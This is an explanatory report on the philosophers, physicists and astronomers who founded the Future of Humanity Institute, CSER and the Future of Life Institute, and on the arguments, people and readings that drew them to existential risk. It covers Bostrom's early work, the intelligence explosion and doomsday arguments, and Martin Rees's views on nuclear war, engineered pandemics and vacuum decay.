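# Physicists, astronomers and philosophers who founded existential-risk institutes and what persuaded them

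## Who founded these institutes, and what does being persuaded mean?

An existential risk is a threat that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and artificial intelligence. Between 2005 and 2014, eight people founded three institutes to study such threats or campaign against them: the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in the United States. Five of the eight were philosophers, physicists or astronomers, and most of those five had careers in subjects that have little to do with disasters. Several have since explained in essays, lectures and interviews why they took up existential risk.

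### The institutes and their founders

| Institute | Founded | Founders and their fields | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI, University of Oxford | 2005 | Nick Bostrom, philosopher | Closed since 16 April 2024 |
| CSER, University of Cambridge | 2012 | Martin Rees, astronomer; Huw Price, philosopher; Jaan Tallinn, programmer trained in physics | Active, within Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity |
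| FLI, non-profit organisation, United States | 2014 | Max Tegmark, physicist; Anthony Aguirre, physicist; Jaan Tallinn; Victoria Krakovna, statistician; Meia Chita-Tegmark, psychologist | Active; Tegmark chairs the board and Aguirre is president and chief executive |

Oxford first took on FHI for three years, with money from James Martin through the Oxford school that then bore his name. Sandberg, one of the institute's long-serving researchers, writes in its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that Martin's role "cannot be overstated". Martin thought this century would make or break civilisation, and he argued for FHI whenever he visited Oxford. He was the institute's patron, but Bostrom founded it. FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the Covid pandemic. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020, and in late 2023 decided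 not to renew the remaining contracts. On the institute's side of the dispute, staff attributed the closure to "administrative headwinds" in a statement quoted by the technology news site 404 Media, and Sandberg describes a slow suffocation by bureaucracy.

In November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced that a philosopher, a scientist and a software engineer had jointly proposed CSER. The first postdoctoral researchers arrived only in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*, so for almost three years the centre was mainly its three founders and their advisers. One adviser was the physicist Stephen Hawking, who founded none of the three institutes. The political scientist S. M. Amadae, whose research includes nuclear war, has directed CSER since March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*.

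Tallinn is the only person who appears twice in the table, and his label has changed over the years. Cambridge's announcement introduced him as a software engineer. When the three founders gave a joint public lecture in February 2014, they described themselves in *Existential Risk* as a philosopher, an astronomer and an entrepreneur (Price, Rees and Tallinn, 2014). Tallinn helped to found Skype, the internet telephone company, and came to the subject as a programmer, so despite his training in physics, his case is little evidence of what convinces working physicists.

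The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its launch at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2014. Its *Our history* page credits the founding to its board members. The five people in the table are the founders named on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited means. In 2026, FLI's *Our people* page still listed the same five as the board, but gave only Tegmark the title of founder. FLI has never been a university department. It makes grants, lobbies governments and organises public appeals, including the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause in training AI systems larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

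The three institutes also shared people and money. Sandberg reports that FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became CSER's first executive director and that FHI researchers received $1.8 million from FLI's first round of grants in 2015. These ties matter because eight founders' agreement that humanity is in danger does not amount to eight separate assessments if some of them learned of the danger from the others.

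### Existential risk and superintelligence

The founders' institutions have defined "existential risk" differently. Sandberg says FHI uses the term for the ways humanity could go prematurely extinct or "lose its long-term potential". The University of Cambridge's donor page, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, defines it more narrowly as a risk that threatens the existence of the whole species. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe under FHI's definition but not under the donor page's, since the species would survive. CSER's own statement of aims falls somewhere between the two, because it adds the collapse of civilisation to extinction. This report uses the wider sense from here on.

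Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, two philosophers at FHI, later tied the wider sense to the expected value of the future. To calculate it, one multiplies the value of each possible future by its probability and adds up the results. An existential catastrophe is then an event that wipes out a large part of that sum. On this definition, the harm lies mostly in what never happens afterwards, so a person who gives little weight to people not yet born will be much less alarmed by the loss. Two founders could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about how much the risks matter.

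"Global catastrophic risk", a term often used alongside "existential risk", covers worldwide disasters from which humanity could recover. Someone can think a terrible pandemic is likely this century but human extinction is very unlikely.

A superintelligence is a machine far better than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Journalists use the word a little more loosely. A September 2026 CBS News report, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, described it as a still-theoretical AI agent smarter than the sharpest human minds. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar, a machine that can do roughly the range of intellectual work a person can. Neither threshold marks the point where danger begins. In the same report, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that an AI can become very dangerous by surpassing people at enough things,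 even if it doesn't surpass them at everything.

### The intelligence explosion

Most of the founders encountered some form of the same argument about superintelligence. Its core comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by I. J. Good, a Cambridge-trained mathematician who broke codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. Price and Tallinn added a modern opening and ending in Cambridge's 2012 announcement. The combined argument runs as follows.

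1. Matter can think. Brains do it inside a container the size of a skull, so the complexity that thinking requires has a fixed upper limit.
2. The complexity of computers keeps rising, and it would be rash to assume that it will stop short of that limit.
3. People will therefore, sooner or later, build a machine that surpasses them at intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so the machine surpasses them at that too.
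4. Such a machine can design a better machine than its human makers could. They could manage nothing better than the machine itself, so its design will be an improvement on itself.
5. The improved machine is a better designer still, and it repeats the step. Each round raises the very ability that drives the next one. This is the intelligence explosion.
6. The process soon yields a superintelligence, and people have no further need to invent anything.
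7. Whichever kind of being is most capable controls the surroundings of the rest. Humanity's future would then depend on what the machine does.

Good himself was hopeful. He thought that human survival depended on building the machine, provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Price was more pessimistic and compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, which are dying out because people arrange the environment to suit themselves, without any hostility towards the animals. Someone can therefore accept that the explosion would happen without accepting that it would be dangerous. Good and Price differ over whether anyone can make the machine docile, and the first six steps have no bearing on that.

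Some steps in the argument are weaker than they look. The size of the skull limits how complex a thinking device has to be, but an engineer can't learn from that limit how to build one, and fast hardware can't think without the right program. The Cambridge announcement places the critical point where computers reach the human capacity to write programs, but a machine that merely equals its designers has no obvious way to outdo them unless it works faster or in thousands of copies. Good began with a machine that already far surpassed every human, so its ability to design a better one follows at once, but the whole difficulty then lies in building that first machine.

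The word "explosion" rests on a further assumption about returns. Suppose the first round of redesign adds ten points to a machine's ability, the next adds five, the next two and a half, and so on. The rounds never end and the total gain never passes twenty points. A common way to write the question down is

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = c\,I^{r}$$

where $I$ is the machine's ability, $t$ is time, $c$ is a positive constant and $r$ measures how strongly ability feeds back into further improvement. If $r$ is below 1, growth continues but falls behind an exponential. At exactly 1 it is exponential, and above 1 the equation runs off to infinity in a finite time, which in practice means until some physical limit stops it. Good's reasoning shows that a feedback exists. It does not fix $r$, and a reader who accepted every numbered step could still expect the climb to take a century.

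The founders were never worried only about artificial intelligence. The centre Cambridge announced was also to study biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change, and the magazine journalist Coghlan (2012), in *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction*, listed nuclear war and laboratory-made plagues among the centre's subjects. The argument for worrying about these hazards is shorter than Good's, because the weapons and pathogens exist and the dispute is about how likely the worst outcome is.

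### What a founder may credit

When people explain why they changed their minds, they tend to mention whatever they remember best. That may be an argument, a person or a book, which are different kinds of cause.

An argument should be equally strong whoever makes it. If a founder says the intelligence explosion argument persuaded him, others can check its premises and whether its conclusion follows, and judge whether he was right to be persuaded.

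A personal contact is a meeting or a friendship. It may convey an argument, but it also provides testimony, which means the other person's belief counts as evidence apart from the reasons they give. A listener may reasonably think that a sensible engineer would not worry about a danger without cause. If the listener gives the danger a 1 in 100 chance of being real, and judges that the engineer would be three times as likely to worry if it were real as if it were not, the estimate should rise to about 3 in 100. If the engineer would worry in either case, the estimate should not change, and a second engineer who picked up the worry from the first adds almost nothing. The listener may also feel flattered or encouraged, or be invited to join something, none of which bears on whether the danger is real.

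A reading is a book, paper or essay. It can persuade through its argument or its author's authority, and often through both. Unlike most conversations, it leaves a record, so a historian can compare what the author wrote with what a founder remembers taking from it.

In practice these overlap, as when a friend recommends the book that contains the argument. To separate them, it helps to ask whether the founder would have been persuaded if an anonymous stranger had sent him the same reasons. If so, the argument persuaded him, even if he remembers the friend fondly. The test is hypothetical, and the founder's own answer may be wrong.

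### Possible, urgent, worth one's time

"Persuaded" can also mean several things. A person may come to think an existential risk is possible, come to think it is urgent, or give time or reputation to the cause. Each requires more than the one before.

It is easy to be persuaded that a risk is possible. In a 2012 Cambridge lecture reported in *The Intelligence Stairway* (Loveless, 2012), Tallinn argued that nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe from AGI, but that it is above zero and the subject therefore deserves attention. The premise is hard to deny, but the conclusion needs more support, because almost any disaster one can describe has a probability above zero and nobody can attend to them all.

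A risk is urgent if it is probable enough to matter, given the stakes, and there is some reason to think that work done now will help more than work done later. A physicist might grant that machines could one day escape human control and still hold that research on the problem is premature, because nobody yet knows what the machines will look like. Price answered this kind of doubt in 2012 by arguing that the problem should be studied because nobody can predict the outcome and so much is at stake.

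A person's decision to give time or reputation depends on things that aren't part of the argument, such as how much they have to lose, whether others are already doing the work well, and who is asking. People also give different amounts. Bostrom built his working life around FHI for nearly two decades, while an adviser may lend a name and attend the occasional meeting, and someone who signs an open letter gives even less. The founders of CSER stated that they aimed to steer some of Cambridge's intellectual resources, and some "of the reputation built on its past and present scientific pre-eminence", towards humanity's long-term future.

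Someone may also act on a risk he thinks improbable, because the stakes are high and hardly anyone else is working on it, while plenty of people think a risk urgent and do nothing. Founding an institute is therefore poor evidence of how probable the founder thought the danger was, and a colleague's refusal to join is equally poor evidence that he thought it absurd.

### Where the accounts come from

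The evidence about what persuaded the founders varies in quality. Some wrote essays about it, and several wrote books, including Rees's *Our Final Century* (2003) and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Their public talks survive as recordings, abstracts or, in the case of Tallinn's 2012 talk, a listener's summary. Journalists have interviewed and profiled the founders. The institutes' own pages give dates and titles but little about motives.

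Much of this material consists of later accounts of how someone came to a belief or a decision. Sandberg calls his history of FHI an "oral history" and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. The quotations in Cambridge's 2012 announcement are much closer to the events, but the announcement was meant to win support for a centre that did not yet have a research staff. Books that predate an institute have one advantage, since hindsight cannot have shaped them. *Our Final Century* came out nine years before CSER, so Rees's alarm, at least, did not come from the centre he later helped to found.

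## What drew Nick Bostrom to existential risk?

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the oldest of the three institutes, three years after he introduced the term "existential risk" to the academic literature. He says on his website that he has wondered since his teenage years how present choices affect humanity's long-term future. He wrote a good deal on the subject before founding FHI, so readers can check his recollection against his earlier writing.

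### A library, a poem and a mailing list

Bostrom grew up in Helsingborg, Sweden, and hated school. Khatchadourian (2015), in the *New Yorker* profile *The Doomsday Invention*, describes how in 1989 he wandered into a library and found an anthology of nineteenth-century German philosophy that included Nietzsche and Schopenhauer. He read it in a forest clearing, decided that he had wasted his life so far, and began educating himself. He told Max Raskin much the same story in *Interview with Nick Bostrom*. When Raskin asked whether he had ever had a mentor, Bostrom named the dead authors he read as a teenager.

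The book left Bostrom with a sense of lost time and a wish for knowledge he could act on, but he told neither of them that it had anything to do with human extinction. His *Existential Risks* (2002) mentions Schopenhauer only as someone who thought it better never to exist, a view that Bostrom sets aside.

Bostrom began thinking about machines later. As a student in Stockholm he turned from literature to physics and analytic philosophy. In 1995 he wrote a poem, *Requiem*, about a general who oversleeps, rides after his army and sees a jet pass overhead. The general realises that courage is no match for machines, and finally hands over his command to artificial neural networks, among other things. Bostrom didn't yet know anyone who shared these thoughts.

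Nick Bostrom found the Extropians in 1996, as a graduate student in London, through an online discussion group run by the Extropy Institute in California. They were transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome disease, ageing and even death, and they wanted a superintelligence to speed this up. In 1997 Bostrom co-founded the more academic World Transhumanist Association. He thought hobbyists were discussing questions that deserved full-time research. He shared their expectation that technology would transform human life, but thought too many of them assumed the change would be good.

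The Extropians gave Bostrom company and, for several years, an audience, but they can't have given him the idea that machines might supersede people, because *Requiem* came first. On 12 May 2001 he told their mailing list, in a message headed *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2001), that he had a presentable version of a paper he had just given at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. He planned to give it again at a transhumanist conference in Berlin.

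It is harder to find a writer on machine intelligence who persuaded him. Khatchadourian recounts Good's 1965 argument as part of the field's history but doesn't claim that it persuaded Bostrom. Bostrom credits no such writer in his interview with Raskin or in the account of his career on his website, and he told Raskin that he read no science fiction as a boy. By 2002 he was citing several works on superintelligence, but the citations don't show what first convinced him.

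Daniel Hill, a British philosopher who befriended Bostrom in London, had another explanation. He told Khatchadourian that Bostrom's interest in science grew out of an "understandable desire to live forever". Bostrom has arranged for a company in Arizona to freeze his body after his death, which is consistent with that desire. If he hopes to live for centuries, he has a personal as well as an intellectual stake in humanity's long-term future.

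### The doomsday argument

Bostrom's doctoral thesis centred on the doomsday argument, which holds that our position in the order of human births should make us think it more likely that humanity will end soon. The physicist Brandon Carter devised the argument in the early 1980s, and the philosopher John Leslie defended it at length in *The End of the World* (1996). Khatchadourian doesn't name either man, and neither does Bostrom in his interview with Raskin, but Bostrom's work contains evidence that they influenced him. He could hardly have written his thesis without them, and in the 2002 paper he relies on Leslie's book for facts about plutonium and mass extinctions and recommends it on the ethics of extinction.

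About 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose, for example, that the total number who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that, after considering wars, diseases and everything else, you give the smaller total a probability of 5%.

Now treat yourself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If the total is 200 billion, your chance of having any particular birth rank, such as the 100 billionth, is 1 in 200 billion. If the total is 200 trillion, it is 1 in 200 trillion. Your actual rank is therefore 1,000 times as probable on the smaller total. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, gives

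$$P(\text{smaller total}\mid\text{rank})=\frac{0.05\times 1000}{0.05\times 1000+0.95\times 1}=\frac{50}{50.95}\approx 0.98$$

So 5% becomes about 98%. At today's birth rate the remaining 100 billion births would take less than eight centuries.

The figure depends heavily on the starting estimate. Someone who first gave the smaller total a 1 in 1,000 chance would end at about 50%. The argument shifts a person's existing estimate towards an early end, but it can't supply that estimate.

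One of the first thousand humans could have reasoned the same way and been badly wrong. Defenders accept this objection but point out that such people are rare. If everyone who ever lives bets that the total number of humans will be no more than 20 times their own birth rank, 95% of them will win, however large the total is.

A more serious objection is that a world with 200 trillion people has 1,000 times as many chances to include you, so perhaps your existence favours it by a factor of 1,000. That would exactly cancel the shift and return the probability to 5%. Bostrom rejects this reasoning because it would let philosophers settle questions in cosmology without experiments. If two theories of the universe fitted the data equally well and one implied a trillion times as many observers, they would have to be almost certain that the theory with more observers was true.

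Bostrom's doubts about the doomsday argument concern its reference class, the group from which you are supposedly a random draw. If the class includes only beings much like us, the argument predicts at most the end of such beings, which our descendants could bring about by changing themselves, without anyone being killed. If it includes every later intelligence, one needs a reason to count them all together. In *Anthropic Bias* (2002), the book that followed his thesis, he argued that a person alive today need not choose a class that makes the argument work.

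Bostrom spent years on an argument for imminent doom without accepting its conclusion. In the 2002 paper he wrote that the argument may be sound in theory but that applying it to humanity's actual situation would be a mistake. His website still calls it "inconclusive", though for no trivial reason. He kept a related idea, the observer selection effect. If life on most Earth-like planets dies out before intelligence evolves, every intelligent species will still look back on a history of survival, so our survival is weak evidence that we are safe. In 2005 he and Tegmark applied the idea to physics experiments in a short paper in *Nature*.

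### *Existential Risks*, 2002

The paper Bostrom had announced to the Extropians came out in March 2002, when he was at Yale. In it he sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal. He was already using "existential risk" in the wider sense FHI later adopted.

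Bostrom begins from the claim that humanity can't handle existential risks by trial and error. People learned to cope with fires, epidemics and dangerous animals because those disasters kept happening and someone survived to draw lessons, but extinction would leave no one to learn from it. The main objection is that many extinction risks have smaller counterparts, such as nuclear false alarms and laboratory accidents, that do teach people something. The claim is therefore strongest for a danger that gives no warning on a smaller scale.

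Bostrom also claims that the gravest risks come from new technology. He thinks there was probably no significant existential risk before the mid-twentieth century, apart from a large asteroid or comet. He calls the first atomic explosion the first man-made existential risk, because some physicists feared it might ignite the atmosphere. It couldn't have, but Bostrom measures risk by what people knew at the time. A critic can reply that on this definition ignorance alone creates existential risks, and that a better-informed person may see far fewer.

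He also ranked the ways intelligent life might suddenly end, roughly from most to least probable. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, in the form of microscopic self-copying robots that could consume the biosphere. Nuclear war was second, followed by the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in, badly programmed superintelligence, and an engineered virus. He offered the ranking as a basis for discussion, and his opinion soon changed. Khatchadourian reports that when Bostrom later began a book on all the existential risks, he found the chapters on nanotechnology and bioengineering less and less compelling, while the one on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence*.

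He also considered three indirect arguments about the probability of disaster. He judged the first, the doomsday argument, inapplicable. The second starts from the absence of any visible alien civilisation. Some step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads through space must be extremely improbable, and if that step lies ahead of us, most civilisations like ours destroy themselves. He conceded that the step may well be behind us, perhaps at the origin of life, so the argument gives "subtle hints" at best. The third is his own simulation argument, in which he concluded that almost no civilisations like ours reach an advanced stage, or those that do rarely simulate their ancestors, or we are probably in a simulation.

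From all this Bostrom concluded that putting the probability of an existential disaster below 25% "would be misguided". He called this a subjective opinion, and he didn't calculate it from the three arguments or the list of dangers. He also set no date. The 25% covers more than human extinction, because it includes futures in which people survive but a stable tyranny or a permanent technological standstill limits what they can become.

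He added that even at a probability of about 1%, the subject would deserve very serious attention because so much is at stake. This is the most important step in his argument, since a reader can reject the 25% estimate and still accept it. But this step depends on what exactly would be lost.

### *Astronomical Waste*, 2003

Bostrom tried to put a value on that loss a year later, in *Astronomical Waste*. He argued that an advanced civilisation could turn the universe's unused energy into lives worth living. His case has four premises, each open to an objection.

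1. A civilisation that spread through nearby galaxies could support an enormous number of people, either as biological humans or as minds running on computers. The engineering is conjecture, and the largest totals depend on computers being able to have conscious minds.
2. Every worthwhile life adds value, so a life that never begins is a real loss. Many philosophers deny this, because a person who never exists isn't deprived of anything. On their view extinction would be terrible for its victims, but the missing descendants would not make it worse.
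3. Delay loses a little of the future and extinction loses all of it. If civilisation could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would cost 1% of the total, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth more than avoiding a delay almost that long. This holds only if the danger later falls close to zero. With a steady 1% risk in every century, the expected future is about 99 centuries, and removing all of this century's risk adds only one more.
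4. People alive now can reduce the risk. Bostrom himself is cautious about this. He writes on his website that, if we have missed some crucial consideration, well-intentioned efforts might make things worse.

Bostrom concluded that someone who wants to maximise total welfare should care much more about developing technology safely than about developing it fast. Many of the transhumanists he had started out with wanted speed, and perhaps the part of him that wanted to live forever did too. He had already noticed in the 2002 paper that if what matters is the people alive today, a smooth transition to an advanced future eighty years from now would be a disaster, because nearly all of them would have died by then. He called this a "profound axiological problem", a problem about what is valuable, and left it unsolved.

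The premises also lead to some very strange sums. In one that Khatchadourian reports, a 1% chance of a future filled with digital minds makes reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one per cent worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion present-day lives. Khatchadourian writes of "trillions" of minds, but the sum needs about $10^{42}$. With ten trillion, it yields a billionth of one life, so the result depends almost entirely on the size of the imagined population.

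Many people take this as a reason to distrust the method, because anyone who describes a large enough prize can outweigh any evidence that it is improbable. Bostrom himself wrote a dialogue in which a mugger uses this trick on the philosopher Blaise Pascal. Even so, in the abstract of Bostrom (2013), *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, he maintained that many theories of value, not just his own premises, give enormous expected value to small reductions in existential risk. On his website he denies being a "consequentialist fanatic" who would back any policy that claimed to reduce such a risk. He says that many of his papers trace what follows from particular assumptions and that his overall views are more tentative. Reading only *Astronomical Waste* could therefore give an exaggerated impression of his certainty.

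### Oxford, 2005 to 2024

Bostrom moved from Yale to Oxford in 2003 and founded FHI two years later, aged 32, according to Ross Andersen's 2013 essay in the magazine Aeon. James Martin's money made the institute possible, but Bostrom had circulated *Existential Risks* four years before founding it, so Martin can't have persuaded him to take up the subject. Being at Oxford also helped with the subject's poor reputation. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that cranks had traditionally occupied the field, and that academics avoided it for fear of seeming to be cranks themselves.

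Bostrom says FHI grew from three researchers to about fifty, while Sandberg's figure is forty. Like Sandberg, he blames university bureaucracy for its closure in 2024. He adds that many more people now support this kind of work, so FHI had essentially served its purpose. He has since founded a non-profit, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative.

### Which writings came early enough

*Superintelligence*, Bostrom's best-known book, came out too late to have prompted the founding of CSER, and probably too late to have prompted that of FLI.

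| Date | Bostrom's work | Institutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | *How Long Before Superintelligence?* | |
| 2002 | *Existential Risks*; *Anthropic Bias* | |
| 2003 | *Astronomical Waste* | |
| 2005 | *Nature* paper with Tegmark | FHI founded |
| 2008 | *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited with Milan Ćirković | |
| November 2012 | | Cambridge announces CSER |
| 2013 | *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* | |
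| May 2014 | | FLI holds its launch |
| Mid-2014 | *Superintelligence* | |

Tegmark, however, may have read *Superintelligence* around the time he was helping to set up FLI, since he and Rees both endorsed the book and publishers usually collect endorsements from advance copies. The book still can't explain why CSER was founded.

The earlier work could have reached the founders, and in two cases it clearly did. Tegmark was Bostrom's co-author in 2005, and Rees wrote the foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008. Bostrom was also advising CSER by February 2013, when Andersen's essay appeared, and sat on FLI's science advisory board by November 2015 (Conn, 2015, *From The New Yorker*, FLI website). This doesn't show that he persuaded anyone. Rees had published his own warning in 2003, and people often agree to write a foreword because they already share the editors' concern.

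### What Bostrom says now

By 2026 Bostrom was writing on his website that superintelligence is "presumably not very far off". He says the world could have used the years since his 2014 book to prepare, but mostly spent them on the couch eating potato chips. When Raskin asked whether he felt lucky that his subject had become fashionable, he replied that he would rather have been wrong. He called the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend "an unfortunate vindication".

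That difficulty supports his 2002 worry about badly programmed machines, but it has no bearing on the nanotechnology that he then ranked first, or on whether 25% was a good estimate. Bostrom has not turned against AI. He lists "anti-AI" among the misconceptions about him, and in his 2024 book *Deep Utopia* he considers what people would do with their lives if machines had solved their practical problems.

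## What alarmed the astronomers Martin Rees and Daniel Holz?

When Martin Rees helped to found CSER, he was about seventy and had been Britain's Astronomer Royal since 1995. He had spoken and written about nuclear weapons since the 1980s and about the misuse of biotechnology since at least 2003, so he did not get either concern from Tallinn. Daniel Holz, an astrophysicist at the University of Chicago, set up a laboratory with similar aims about ten years after CSER was founded. His concern also began with nuclear weapons.

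### Pugwash and Joseph Rotblat

Little in Rees's scientific work suggested an interest in catastrophe. He studied mathematics at Cambridge and was considering a career in economics when the discoveries of the mid-1960s drew him to astronomy, according to the Academy of Achievement's *Lord Martin Rees*. His early study of how quasars, the very bright centres of some distant galaxies, are distributed in space helped to discredit the steady-state theory, in which the universe had no beginning.

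Rees's interest in human survival came through politics. He told the Academy of Achievement that in the 1980s he belonged to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and was "quite involved" in Pugwash, a series of conferences where American and Soviet scientists could discuss arms control when their governments were barely talking. Through both he got to know Joseph Rotblat, Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf, who had all worked on the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos and afterwards felt obliged to help control them.

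Asked for his heroes in the *New Statesman*'s *Martin Rees Q&A* (2021), Rees named only Rotblat. He had told Rotblat's story at length in a memorial lecture, published online as *Dark Material* (Rees, 2006). Rotblat thought the only justification for the bomb was to stop Hitler getting one first. He left Los Alamos when that danger had passed, and Rees says no other scientist did so. In 1955 he encouraged Bertrand Russell to write a manifesto on the nuclear peril and persuaded Einstein to sign it. He then attended almost all of the roughly 300 Pugwash meetings that followed.

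Rees took a moral lesson from this. He compares scientists to parents, who can't control what their grown children do but would be at fault if they didn't care. The lesson doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is, so Rees relies on politicians for that. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, admitted long afterwards that the two sides had come very close to nuclear war and had been lucky as well as wise. President Kennedy put the risk at between one in three and one in two. Both men saw the crisis from the inside, so their testimony is worth more than a physicist's guess, but Kennedy's figure was still a guess that nobody can check.

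### Even odds for civilisation

*Our Final Century* (2003) grew out of talks Rees had given to students on arms control, the environment and the responsibilities of scientists. He said in *Our Fragile Future*, an interview with the magazine *Vision*, that he was no expert in many of the sciences involved, so he quoted people who were. In a lecture printed by the *New Statesman* (2014), he described himself as a "citizen scientist" who had strayed far from his comfort zone. His fame as an astronomer is therefore no reason to trust his estimate, and he doesn't claim it is.

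In the book's best-known sentence, Rees put the chance that today's civilisation lasts until 2100 at "no better than 50-50". The diplomat and environmentalist Crispin Tickell quoted it in his review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, and replied that he had greater faith in human ingenuity.

Many people have misreported Rees's estimate. The blurb for the American edition, *Our final hour* (2003), says humanity has a 50-50 chance of surviving the next century. Rees told Vision that he meant the survival of civilisation. He saw a 50% chance of a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, but thought it "unlikely that everyone is going to be wiped out". The British publisher also made the book sound more certain by removing the question mark Rees had put at the end of the British title.

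Rees's 50% therefore can't be compared directly with Bostrom's figure of at least 25%. Rees was estimating the chance of something terrible within a hundred years, from which the survivors might recover, while Bostrom's figure is for existential disaster and has no time limit. Under this report's definitions, much of Rees's 50% is global catastrophic risk.

Rees published no calculation, but it is possible to test whether the figure is wild. A 50% chance over a century corresponds to a steady risk of about 0.7% a year. Now suppose that the century brings two crises as dangerous as the Cuban one, and take Kennedy's lower figure of one in three for each. The chance of at least one war is

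$$1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2=\tfrac{5}{9}\approx 56\%$$

Rees's estimate seems reasonable if Kennedy is trustworthy and two such crises are likely, but a much lower one makes sense if Kennedy exaggerated or leaders have learned from 1962. In the 2006 lecture, Rees justified his worry about another such crisis by pointing out that the last century saw two world wars and the rise and fall of the Soviet Union, and that the next could produce a new nuclear standoff that leaders handle less well.

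When io9, a science and science fiction site, asked Rees around the time CSER was founded whether the odds had changed, he said they were "about the same". Nine years without a catastrophe gave little reason to change them, because such a run is very likely even if the risk is 0.7% a year.

### A single person with a virus

Rees came to fear the deliberate or careless release of an engineered germ more than any other threat. He was already warning about it in 2003 and 2006.

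Building a nuclear weapon requires large, special-purpose facilities that inspectors can find. Biologists use small equipment that many university and industrial laboratories own, most of which has innocent uses. Millions of people will eventually have the skills to use it. A tiny fraction of any population wants to do harm for its own sake, as arsonists and people who write computer viruses do, and scientific training doesn't rid people of fanaticism. In the past such a person could do only limited damage, but with powerful enough tools, one person could cause a global disaster.

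The argument multiplies the number of people able to make a biological weapon by the small chance that any one of them would use it. Suppose two million people have the skills and, in any given year, one in a hundred million of those people would use their skills to kill. That makes 0.02 attacks a year, or two a century, with about an 86% chance of at least one in a century. The result is only as reliable as the two guesses. It also assumes that anyone with the skill and motive will succeed, although making a germ that spreads widely is much harder than growing one.

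Rees has answered the common objection that governments and terrorists have hardly ever used biological weapons. He told the journalist Richard Sergay in about 2017 that groups with definite aims avoid these weapons because nobody can predict whom they will kill. His nightmare is a fanatic who thinks there are too many people on the planet and doesn't care which of them die.

Rees doubts that regulation will help much. In 1975 molecular biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to hold off on some gene-splicing experiments. He thinks that would be harder now, because far more countries do the work and companies have money at stake. He expects global rules on biotechnology to be about as effective as global rules on drugs or tax. He also doesn't want to stop the research. In 2006 he called it naive to hold back a science because of its worst applications, since the same work yields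 medicines.

Rees also thinks modern societies would break more easily than medieval ones. In *A Christmas message from Martin Rees*, he pointed out that English villages kept going after the Black Death killed almost half their people. Because people now expect hospital treatment, he thought order might collapse once hospitals overflowed, when a disease had killed well under 1% of the population. Covid-19 has since given reason to doubt this. It overwhelmed hospitals in several countries and killed a fraction of 1% of the world's population, and societies came under great strain but did not collapse.

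### Could a particle accelerator destroy the vacuum?

Rees has also used physics to argue against an alarm. In 1982 the physicists Michael Turner and Frank Wilczek asked whether empty space is metastable, meaning stable for now but able to drop into a state of lower energy. In *How Stable Is Our Vacuum?* (1983), Rees and the Dutch astrophysicist Piet Hut considered whether an accelerator could trigger the drop.

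A ball in a hollow halfway up a hillside will stay there until something pushes it over the rim. In space, the push would have to create a small bubble of the lower-energy state. The wall of the bubble costs energy and the interior releases it, so the total energy of a bubble of radius $R$ is roughly

$$E(R)=4\pi\sigma R^2-\tfrac{4}{3}\pi\varepsilon R^3$$

where $\sigma$ is the energy of each unit of wall area and $\varepsilon$ is the energy released by each unit of volume. A small bubble costs more than it releases by growing, so it collapses. Once the radius passes $2\sigma/\varepsilon$, growing releases more energy than it costs, and the bubble spreads at almost the speed of light. Particles and forces inside would be different, and atoms as we know them would probably not survive.

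An accelerator packs a great deal of energy into a tiny space, so in principle it might create a large enough bubble. Hut and Rees replied that more energetic collisions have already happened in nature.

1. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space. The most energetic carry about $10^{20}$ electronvolts each, which is millions of times more than any accelerator can give a proton.
2. The energy that counts is the energy available when two particles collide. If such a cosmic ray hits a proton at rest, that energy is about $4\times10^{14}$ electronvolts, some thirty times what the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva achieves. If two of them meet head-on it is $2\times10^{20}$, about fifteen million times what the collider achieves.
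3. Head-on meetings are extremely rare in any one place. But the universe is vast and old, and many must have happened in the part of it from which light has had time to reach us.
4. A bubble that started in any of those collisions would have spread at nearly the speed of light, so it would have reached us by now.
5. We are still here. Those collisions therefore made no such bubble, and the gentler collisions in an accelerator are extremely unlikely to make one.

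The argument rules out danger from any machine whose collisions resemble ones that have happened naturally in much greater numbers. It doesn't show that the vacuum is stable, because space might still decay by itself or in a collision more violent than any cosmic ray has produced. It also doesn't settle some physicists' worry that collisions might produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. Debris from most cosmic-ray collisions flies off at great speed, but an accelerator can leave debris almost at rest, where it might linger. This difference doesn't matter for a vacuum bubble, which would grow either way.

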